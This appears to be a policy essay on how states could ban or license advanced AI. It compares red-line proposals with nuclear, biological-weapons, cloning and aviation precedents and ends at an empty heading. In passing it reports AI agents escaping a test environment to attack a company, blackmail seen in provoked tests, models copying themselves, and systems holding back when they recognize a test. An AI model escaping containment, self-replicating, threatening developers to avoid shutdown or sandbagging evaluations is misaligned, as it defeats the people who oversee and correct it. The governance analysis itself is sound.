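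Even the developer may be slow to notice a loss of control. From July 11 to July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI established only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. It then moved to contain them. A system capable of resisting containment would have had a nine-day head start. A government could also deny for weeks that it had broken the rule, because nobody can tell at the time whether a loss of control is permanent.

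A ban on a capability can take effect earlier than a ban on an outcome, because testers can look for the capability before anyone releases the system. They also need to test during training, when a system could already escape. The developer or an AI safety institute with access to the model can run these tests, but a foreign government without access cannot. Tests can also miss a capability, because the testers gave the system poor instructions or because it recognized the test and held back. A system may also gain the capability later, when a customer connects it to new tools.

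The scientists at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) concede in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". They would therefore set *early-warning thresholds*, levels of capability at which a model may be about to cross a red line, and require much stronger evidence of safety above them.

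Activities are easier to observe. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take about three months to reach the limit. The chip supplier, the owner of the data center and the electric utility would all know about a project of that size before the model was finished.

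However, the compute a dangerous system requires keeps falling. Some estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the compute a language model needs for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, 1,100 chips could produce the same system in the same time three years later. The treaty's limit would have to keep falling, and it would increasingly apply to projects that are easy to hide and mostly harmless.

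### How earlier bans drew the line

States fitted the 1963 nuclear test ban to what they could detect. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* traces eight years of negotiation in which verification was the main obstacle. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a ban needed no inspections because other countries would record any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that only the largest tests were certain to be detected. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring stations on land and 10 on ships, but they accepted that for some tremors only a visit to the site could distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would allow three such visits a year, and it refused when the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven.

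In July 1963 negotiators set underground tests aside and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 10 days. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides agreed that their existing equipment could detect violations. It covers weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion", because nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one without extra controls. The negotiators banned some harmless activity to avoid disputes about purpose.

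The treaty also bans an outcome, the spread of radioactive debris from an underground explosion beyond the borders of the state that conducts it. Neighboring states can detect the debris by sampling the air. This is too late to prevent that explosion, but they survive to protest, and the offender can conduct its next test deeper underground. A ban on losing control of AI could work in the same way for small, temporary losses of control, but not for a permanent one.

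The ban was limited to detectable tests, and the three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, went on to conduct more than a thousand tests underground. The treaty reduced fallout, which was its stated aim, but did much less to slow the development of weapons. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centers could have a similar result if developers found ways to make progress in smaller ones.

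The Biological Weapons Convention restricts biological agents by purpose and has no list of forbidden organisms. Under Article I, reproduced on the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, states may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine maker may therefore keep a little anthrax, but would struggle to justify a ton of it. The rule applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it also covers organisms that nobody knew how to engineer in 1972.

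A purpose test is hard to apply because outsiders have to judge what a laboratory intends, and the convention has no inspectors to help them. The test would also suit some AI risks better than others. A state could reasonably ask why a company had trained a model on methods for spreading pathogens. But a developer who lost control of an AI system would almost certainly have had a peaceful purpose, so a rule modeled on Article I would not cover the outcome that matters most for existential safety.

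States have also banned a weapon before it came into regular use. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, which took effect in July 1998. In a statement reproduced in *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Acronym Institute, 1998), the International Committee of the Red Cross called this the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield. However, *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier who was blinded in one eye by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991, and whom the Red Cross counted among the first known victims of such weapons.

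The United States changed its position quickly. In January 1995 its delegate said that a protocol banning blinding lasers was not "advisable" because it would interfere with legitimate military lasers, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Nine months later states adopted a narrow text. It prohibits only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", so armies can still use lasers against cameras and gunsights. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, considered the military value of blinding lasers limited. Governments therefore gave up little that they wanted. This precedent shows that a ban can come before the harm, but governments and companies expect far more from advanced AI than any army expected from blinding lasers.

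The negotiations on human cloning failed even though hardly any government defended cloning to produce a child. A group including Costa Rica and the United States wanted a treaty that also banned cloning embryos for medical research. Belgium proposed banning reproductive cloning and letting each country decide about research. In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the General Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions (recorded in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*). The Center for Genetics and Society's *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that supporters of the total ban always had more votes than their opponents but never enough for a binding worldwide treaty.

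In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). The text urges states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide which kinds that covers. The British representative said that the declaration would not affect his country's position. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, he said a convention on reproductive cloning had been lost because some governments would not accept other states' decisions to allow controlled research. Supporters of an AI ban similarly risk losing a prohibition that nearly everyone accepts if they attach a disputed one to it.

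### Red lines proposed for AI

In March 2024, IDAIS participants in Beijing proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should act to unduly increase its power and influence. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. And none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed the proposal.

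Most of these lines name capabilities, so testers could in principle check for them in advance. The line on power is about conduct, so a breach might be detectable only once a system had begun to act. Somebody also has to decide when a system has crossed a line. OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability in September 2026 suggests that the model had at least come close to the line on cyberattacks, but no public authority was responsible for deciding whether it had crossed it. The Venice statement would give domestic authorities that responsibility.

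The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on September 22, 2025. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the UN General Assembly. Three nonprofits organized it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed, including former heads of state and 10 Nobel laureates. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but left governments to choose the lines.

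Supporters of the call distinguish two kinds of prohibition in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. Forbidden uses restrict what people do with a system, and forbidden behaviors restrict how the system is designed. For example, a rule on use would prohibit a fraudster from telling an AI system to pose as someone's daughter, while a rule on behavior would require the developer to build a system that never claims to be human, whatever its user asks. The post's examples also include mass surveillance, social scoring, autonomous weapons and help with biological weapons.

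This breadth probably helped the organizers collect signatures from human rights advocates as well as AI researchers, but it could make agreement between governments harder. A state that already uses AI for surveillance would have to give up something it values, whereas no state wants to lose control of AI. The cloning talks suggest that governments should negotiate a ban on AI surveillance separately from a ban on losing control of AI.

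The American government's first response was hostile. Days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". His statement did not rule out an agreement made directly between governments. But by early December 2026, governments did not appear to have reached the agreement that the signatories wanted by the end of that month.

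The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, is shorter and goes further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". In *From Slaves to Synths*, the law professor Chesterman (2026) counts some 68,000 signatures in late 2025. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama.

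The condition about public support answers the complaint that developers never asked people whether they accept the risk. But the statement does not specify who would measure that support, or whether it means a majority in every country or worldwide. It also does not specify how scientists would establish a consensus, or at what point work on AI becomes the development of superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since written a draft agreement that addresses some of these details. In September 2026 the campaigner Andrea Miotti repeated the demand in *Time*. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot".

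Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the idea in his opening speech to the Human Rights Council on September 7, 2026. He said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for "cast iron guarantees" of its safety. At a minimum, he wanted "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" to agree on red lines, with independent verification, according to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026). This group is much smaller than the UN's membership, and it would include the few countries that make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them.

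Türk proposed no wording for the red lines, and his office cannot bind states. He did say that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the example of escape to the attack on Hugging Face. Developers have seen blackmail only in tests designed to provoke it. Türk's criterion would apply only after a system had escaped or made a threat, so it would be more useful as a reason to stop using similar systems than as a way to prevent the first escape.

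### Self-replication, drafted three ways

Supporters of the Global Call consider self-replication easier to define than most red lines because it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes". It is therefore a fair test of how well a ban could work. An AI system copies itself when it gets its own *weights*, the numbers that it learned in training, running on another computer. A rule against doing this without permission could take any of these forms:

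| What the rule names | Draft wording | Who could tell | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No AI system may run in copies that no responsible person has authorized. | Whoever finds a copy, such as a cloud company | After the copying |
| Capability | No one may build an AI system that can copy itself to outside computers without human help. | Testers with access to the model | Before release, if the tests work |
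| Activity | No one may run an AI agent with access to both its own weights and the open internet. | Inspectors with access to the developer's computers | Before the copying |

A ban that applies only once a system has copied itself would not cover systems that can do so but have not yet. It would also be hard to enforce, since an unauthorized copy on a rented server looks much like any other program. A cloud company might investigate an unpaid bill or strange traffic, but a copy that paid on time could run for months. Finding one copy would not reveal how many others there were.

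A ban on the ability to replicate would apply earlier than a ban on replication itself, but that ability consists mostly of ordinary skills. A system has to locate files, rent a server, and install and start software. Companies want AI agents that can do all this with their customers' programs, and the same agent could do it with its own weights if it obtained them. A strict interpretation of the ban would therefore prohibit many useful agents, while under a looser one, compliance would depend on how well the developer guards the weights rather than on the system itself.

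Whether a model has crossed the self-replication red line can depend on how the line is read. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two openly available models had crossed it, because one produced working copies of itself in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent. The researchers had given the models access to their own files, along with software for carrying out tasks in several steps. The models did not have to steal weights, pay for a server or hide from anyone. Under the Beijing wording, one could argue that setting up the experiment counted as human approval and help, so neither model crossed the line.

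The activity version gives an inspector something definite to check, but it misses a system that breaks through the barrier. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face although they were not supposed to. The activity version also fails for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Any agent that runs on such a model and has an internet connection can get its own weights. The states would have to ban these agents or exempt them, and an exemption would leave a very large gap. They would also have to exempt researchers who test whether a system can replicate.

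Each version covers part of what the others miss, so states could combine them. They could use the outcome to state the agreement's purpose, the capability to decide which systems need close attention, and the activity to give developers a duty that others can check. The 1963 test ban combined an outcome with an activity by aiming to end radioactive contamination and prohibiting certain explosions. All three versions also need to define what counts as permission, because otherwise a thief who stole the weights could approve the copying.

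### Agreeing on a goal before the details

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that states rarely know a treaty's technical rules when they begin to negotiate, and that they end up with strong treaties when they share a clear goal. He is responding to critics of an AI treaty, who often say that nobody knows what its technical rules would be. His main example is nuclear weapons. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war but disagreed about how, so they negotiated a series of agreements on parts of the problem, including testing in 1963 and the spread of weapons in 1968. His example of failure is the pandemic treaty that members of the World Health Organization decided to pursue in 2021 without settling what it was for. He thinks they ended up with almost no real commitments. For AI, he proposes the goal that nobody builds superintelligence until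 it is known to be safe. Negotiators would work out later which chips to track and where to set the limits.

The history of nuclear treaties supports his point about definitions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not define a nuclear weapon, but states have been able to apply it for more than half a century because everyone involved knew roughly what one was. During the test ban talks, governments argued about seismic stations and the number of inspections, and had little reason to argue about what an explosion was. By contrast, experts could disagree about whether a system was superintelligent even after testing it, and an agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to apply before any such system existed.

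The goal was also less widely shared than Manheim claims. He writes that nuclear powers have generally adopted a policy of no first use, but of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only China has an unconditional one. The cloning talks also weaken his argument, because governments agreed on the central goal of preventing reproductive cloning, yet the talks failed over the scope of the ban.

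Manheim discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal with a similar goal but a different method, and the dispute left states without an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons for two decades. He concedes that the world was lucky that nuclear weapons developed slowly. If AI develops faster, states may not have 20 years to turn a shared goal into rules.

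Public fear also pushed governments toward the test ban. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll produced about 15 megatons, almost twice the predicted yield, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People on every continent could understand what they wanted to stop. Advanced AI has not yet caused anything comparable, and some prominent researchers still deny that the danger exists. A serious accident could change that, but an agreement reached only after a disaster may come too late for the largest risks.

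Manheim's argument is therefore a good reply to people who refuse to start negotiating until there is a finished text, but it does not show that negotiations would produce an enforceable ban in time. It applies best to bans on activities, because both sides can recognize data centers and chips, as they could recognize a nuclear test.

### Objections

Many critics say that red lines are too vague to enforce. Supporters of the Global Call answer that policymakers can start with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behavior, then use individual cases to narrow the gray area between them. They try this for power-seeking in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which suggests prohibiting any action that gives an AI system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that installed a better search program at its user's request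 might well break that rule, so the definition needs more work. The method looks more promising for self-replication, where the disputed cases mostly concern access and permission. States can also accept considerable vagueness, since Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not specify what quantity of anthrax is prohibited. But without inspectors, each government decides for itself whether it is complying with a vague rule.

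A ban could also stop useful research. The same supporters admit that developers of today's large language models probably could not prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. If governments demanded proof before allowing any use, they would halt much of the industry, including work on medicine and AI safety. The supporters reply that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, regardless of what developers can currently prove. That position is reasonable for systems that might escape control but much harder to defend for a chatbot that might pretend to be human, so the burden of proof ought to vary with the harm.

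The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids this drawback because its signatories want to prohibit only systems well beyond those now in use. But their first condition may be hard to meet, since scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe when nobody may build one to find out. They could study weaker systems and try to prove things about stronger ones, but they might never be confident enough to agree. Supporters would probably accept an indefinite ban in that case, while opponents would object that people had lost cures and other benefits. The 1963 treaty had a similar drawback on a smaller scale because it hampered American plans to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosives. Few people regret that today, partly because engineers had other ways to dig.

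Chesterman warns that a prohibition may drive development underground or offshore. A data center with tens of thousands of chips is harder to move than a small laboratory because it needs a large power supply and a government willing to host it. This reduces the risk for now, but the risk will grow if developers learn to train equally capable systems with far fewer chips.

The last objection is that a ban would freeze today's understanding of AI in a treaty. Supporters can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties have met about every five years since 1980 and have added agreed interpretations without rewriting the text. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has been harder to update because any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. In 1988 six countries proposed extending it to underground tests, but at the amendment conference in January 1991 the United States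 made clear that it would block any change. A separate treaty covering all nuclear tests followed in 1996 but has never entered into force.

Five years is also a long time in AI, as Anthropic's repeated revisions of its own policy in 2026 suggest. A ban on losing control of AI would probably need few changes over that period, but a limit on training compute could be obsolete before the first review conference. States that adopted a compute limit would have to let a smaller body adjust it between conferences, and trust that body with a decision worth billions of dollars to the companies affected.

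## Proving safety before a system is built or released

A ban stops careful developers as well as careless ones. Governments can instead prohibit an activity by default and license anyone who shows it is safe enough, as they do with reactors and airliners. Several proposals would treat the most capable AI models the same way. The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to prove such a model is safe.

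### The burden of proof

Whoever carries the *burden of proof* has to persuade the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 AI models, and tests show that 10 are dangerous and 30 are safe but are inconclusive for the other 60. If the regulator has to prove danger, 90 models go ahead, compared with 30 if the developers have to prove safety.

The burden of proof also affects who pays for evidence and who gains from delay. A company that needs approval has a reason to fund safety research and finish it quickly. If the regulator has to prove danger, the company earns money for as long as the investigation lasts. The company also usually knows more about its system than the regulator does. When New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests at the International Court of Justice in 1995, Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued in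 dissent that the party creating a threat should have to disprove it, since that party may hold most of the relevant information (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*).

When developers bear the burden of proof, the regulator also blocks some harmless models. If 55 of the 60 doubtful models are harmless, it blocks 55 useful products to stop five dangerous ones. As with red lines, whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm would be.

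In *Taking control*, the campaigner Miotti (2025) argues that AI companies' scaling policies put the burden of proof on the wrong party, because a company may keep building until testers show that a model already has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this criticism, since the company now writes its own assessment of the risks. But its own executives decide whether the assessment is good enough, so the company doesn't face much of a burden of proof.

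### How regulators approve reactors and aircraft

Under the traditional American procedure, a utility applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit before it builds a reactor. Its preliminary safety analysis report describes the site, the intended design and the accidents the plant should withstand. To get the operating license it needs to run the plant, the utility later submits a final report on the finished design, operating limits and emergency plans. (A newer procedure combines the two approvals.) NRC staff question the analysis and write their own evaluation, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can add an outside opinion. Neighbors can contest the license at a hearing, where the applicant carries the burden of proof. The NRC requires "reasonable assurance," not certainty, that the plant can operate without endangering the public.

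A regulator can refuse an application for lack of evidence, without finding that the design is dangerous. In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the plant's safety systems. Oklo remained free to apply again. A refusal can also come when a plant is nearly finished. In January 1984 a licensing board denied an operating license to the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in some contractors' quality control. The utility produced more evidence about the work, and the board approved the plant that October.

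Aircraft manufacturers may build a prototype before regulators approve its design, although they need permission for test flights. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one. If the design has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then submits drawings, calculations and the results of ground and flight tests. If the design fails a requirement, the company normally changes the design and tests it again. Airlines cannot put the aircraft into service until the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate.

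The Boeing 737 MAX passed through this process with a fatal flaw. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing did not fully explain how powerfully new software could push the plane's nose down. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. AI regulators would be at least as exposed to this problem, because most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them.

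The timing of nuclear approval suits AI better than that of aircraft approval. A faulty prototype aircraft mainly endangers its test crew, so an aviation regulator can wait until there is something to test. An AI system could escape before a regulator examined it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test. A regulator would therefore have to give a first approval before a large training run. There would be no finished model to examine, but the developer could submit its containment plan and results from smaller models, much as a utility submits a preliminary design. A second approval could come before the developer uses the model internally, and a third before it releases the model.

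### What a safety case contains

A company can meet its burden of proof with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator identifies what could go wrong, explains what prevents it and gives evidence that the precautions work. The Health and Safety Executive must accept the case before the installation may operate. Because the regulator does not prescribe each precaution, the method can accommodate a technology that changes quickly.

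A requirement to prove safety can also produce paperwork that doesn't show a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI company that has released ten models without a disaster could easily assume that its next model must be safe too.

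The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) worked with GovAI on a template for making this case about cyberattacks, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The developer lists the attacks that could cause serious harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for each, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to make it succeed. Each step can go wrong, because the list may omit an attack, the tasks may not represent the attacks well, or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

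Once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to argue that protective measures will contain it. OpenAI reached that point with GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability. This argument is harder to make than showing that a model lacks the capability, because it has to cover everything that users, thieves and the model itself might do to defeat the measures. Researchers hope to use mathematical proofs, but Scholefield and colleagues describe these as a longer-term prospect.

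### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time in November 2024. Under the treaty, countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to a loss of control. Development could continue until then, which was meant to make the treaty more acceptable than an immediate worldwide pause. Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, published a fuller version in March 2025.

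The treaty would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The proposal does not specify the amount. AI safety institutes would set it, and could revise it and add other measures. The rules would ideally apply to both companies and governments, and to both military and civilian models. Unlike several earlier proposals, this one makes no exception for an international laboratory.

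Institutes or other public bodies would examine each covered model during development, at intervals the institutes approved. They would need more access than an ordinary customer has. With the fullest access, they could inspect the model's weights and internal activity and retrain it to see what it can do. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management, because those audits usually require less sensitive information. Institutes would probably also have to accept one another's results, since a government is unlikely to let foreign officials inspect its companies' most valuable models.

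The trigger for a pause is less clear. The proposal says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next sentence requires states to ensure a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarizes the proposal in the second way. If an institute finished its tests and still could not tell whether a model was dangerous, only the first sentence would stop the developer. This may well be the usual situation, so negotiators would have to choose between the two readings. Safety cases would push the treaty toward the first, but the proposal says only that institutes "may" require them.

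They also do not specify what would end a pause. The Time article implies a condition, since it would allow a laboratory to develop more general AI after showing a regulator that the risk of losing control was low enough (for example, 0.002 percent a year). On that reading, a pause is like the NRC's refusal of Oklo's application, because the developer can return with better evidence. Without a written condition, a government under commercial pressure could declare the danger over, or a rival could insist indefinitely that it remained.

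The treaty also relies on institutions that are not ready for the task. The American and British governments set up their institutes without any power to stop a model. Barten's article listed China among the countries with an institute, but four months later the paper reported that China had no official one, only five organizations that share the functions of one. Giving these bodies the power to halt projects worth billions of dollars would require new laws in every participating country.

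### Where earlier proposals agree and disagree

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 before writing their own. Most use a training compute threshold to decide which models need attention. The proposals also tend to call for revising the threshold as algorithms improve, using test results to help decide whether development continues, and strong security against theft at companies whose models exceed the threshold.

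They disagree about the number. A treaty drafted by Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP. The researcher Tolga Bilge chose 10²³. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10²⁵. The last column below assumes the same chip speed as the earlier example, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

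| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |

The lowest threshold would cover a graduate student with one good chip, while the highest would cover only well-funded companies and governments. Even PauseAI's figure is a tenth of the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order. The low thresholds were chosen partly because better algorithms might make small projects dangerous, but a rule that covers thousands of harmless projects would be expensive to run and easy to ridicule.

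Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory may work. In Miotti's plan, this laboratory is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have a monopoly on models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge's proposal would also ban everyone from training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. MAGIC would set the thresholds while pursuing the most advanced project in the world, so it would have a stake in where they were set. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

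Researchers also disagree about who has to prove what. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone accepts a pause. He wants tests that could convincingly show this, such as a randomized trial of whether AI helps people without training make a biological weapon. Miotti wants developers to show that their systems are safe, well understood and controllable. Righetti's view is probably the better prediction of how politicians will behave today. It is a much weaker rule for loss of control, because the most convincing evidence of that danger would be an actual loss of control.

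### Checking another country's approvals

A national license protects foreigners only if the regulator that issued it is competent and honest. States can check this by examining one another's regulators, without inspecting every company.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 relies on peer review to hold governments to their duties. Its parties must forbid anyone to operate a nuclear power plant without a license and ensure that safety assessments take place before construction and before operation. They must also keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. About every three years, each government reports on how it meets these duties, other governments send written questions, and they all discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no penalties and no inspectors of its own.

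Japan took part in these reviews while its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan separated the two only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Peer review may have improved regulation in less visible ways, but it did not correct this obvious weakness in time. Governments would find a similar arrangement for AI fairly easy to accept, because they would choose what to disclose. For the same reason, it would reveal little about a state determined to protect a favored company.

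The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, goes further by sending auditors to check whether a government has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting faults. ICAO publishes its results and warns other states about the most serious failures. It cannot ground an airline, but governments can act on its findings. After ICAO issued a warning about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA, which makes its own assessments, barred new Thai services to the United States. Thailand recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. The FAA did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

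Trager and colleagues would apply a similar method to AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. To qualify, a country would have to adopt the agreed minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. They suggest requiring licenses for frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. Data centers would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers or projects, making it hard for a company to avoid the regulator by renting computers elsewhere in the country.

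Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. International penalties often fail because each government waits for another to bear the cost of imposing them. The authors suggest eventually making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

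The plan protects commercial secrets better than international inspection of companies would, because each company would deal mainly with its own government. Small countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. But a certificate would show only that a country's regulator was generally adequate, and a single mistaken approval could lead to a catastrophe. Trager, Kreps and Harack also exempt military and intelligence systems in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, because they expect those systems to need separate rules. A government could therefore continue a dangerous project by moving it to the defense ministry.

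Thailand gave way because it needed access to much larger markets. The United States and China have less to fear from exclusion, and other countries would suffer badly if they had to give up American or Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others could follow. Once the leading states had agreed on strict rules, their plan would probably work best at stopping developers from moving to countries with weak ones.

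### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that the *precautionary principle* gives states a duty to act on AI risk without a new treaty. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues say the principle has since spread to public health and hazardous technologies and become a general principle of international law. They conclude that because many experts warn that AI could cause human extinction, governments must respond even though other experts disagree.

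Some court decisions support Druzin and colleagues. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the precautionary principle in finding that Romania had not properly assessed an industrial danger. Druzin and colleagues also base an argument on the right to life. Human rights law binds governments and not companies, but they argue that it obliges governments to protect people from private AI developers too.

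Each step is open to dispute, as the authors partly acknowledge. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized the precautionary principle as part of general international law. Some scholars confine it to the environment. On a weaker reading, it allows a government to take precautions but does not require any. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help interpret the treaty between them but did not reverse the burden of proof under it.

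States can agree to shift the burden of proof. Under the 1992 convention on the marine environment of the northeast Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not harm people or marine life. An AI treaty could contain a similar clause. Without one, a developer's government could cite the pulp mills judgment and insist that others prove the danger.

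Critics also object to precaution itself. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is speculative, and that regulators should wait until they know more. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle because they can forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception when nobody can estimate the probability of a potential catastrophe, and favors a large margin of safety in those cases. That is a good answer to McGinnis's use of Sunstein, but it does not determine how large the margin should be. The Rio wording also refers to cost-effective measures, so a government could accept the duty and still argue that audits were enough.

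Enforcement is also a problem. Druzin and colleagues point out that existing human rights courts could hear a complaint about AI. But neither the United States nor China accepts the jurisdiction of a regional human rights court. China also has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty containing the right to life, though customary law still requires it to respect that right. A lawsuit would have better prospects against a European government, which could regulate AI sold in its territory but could not stop a training run in California.

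The weaker reading could help defend the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that banned uncertified AI could cite Hinton and Bengio even if most experts sided with LeCun. The ban would still have to satisfy the other rules of trade law.

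### Whether developers can produce the evidence

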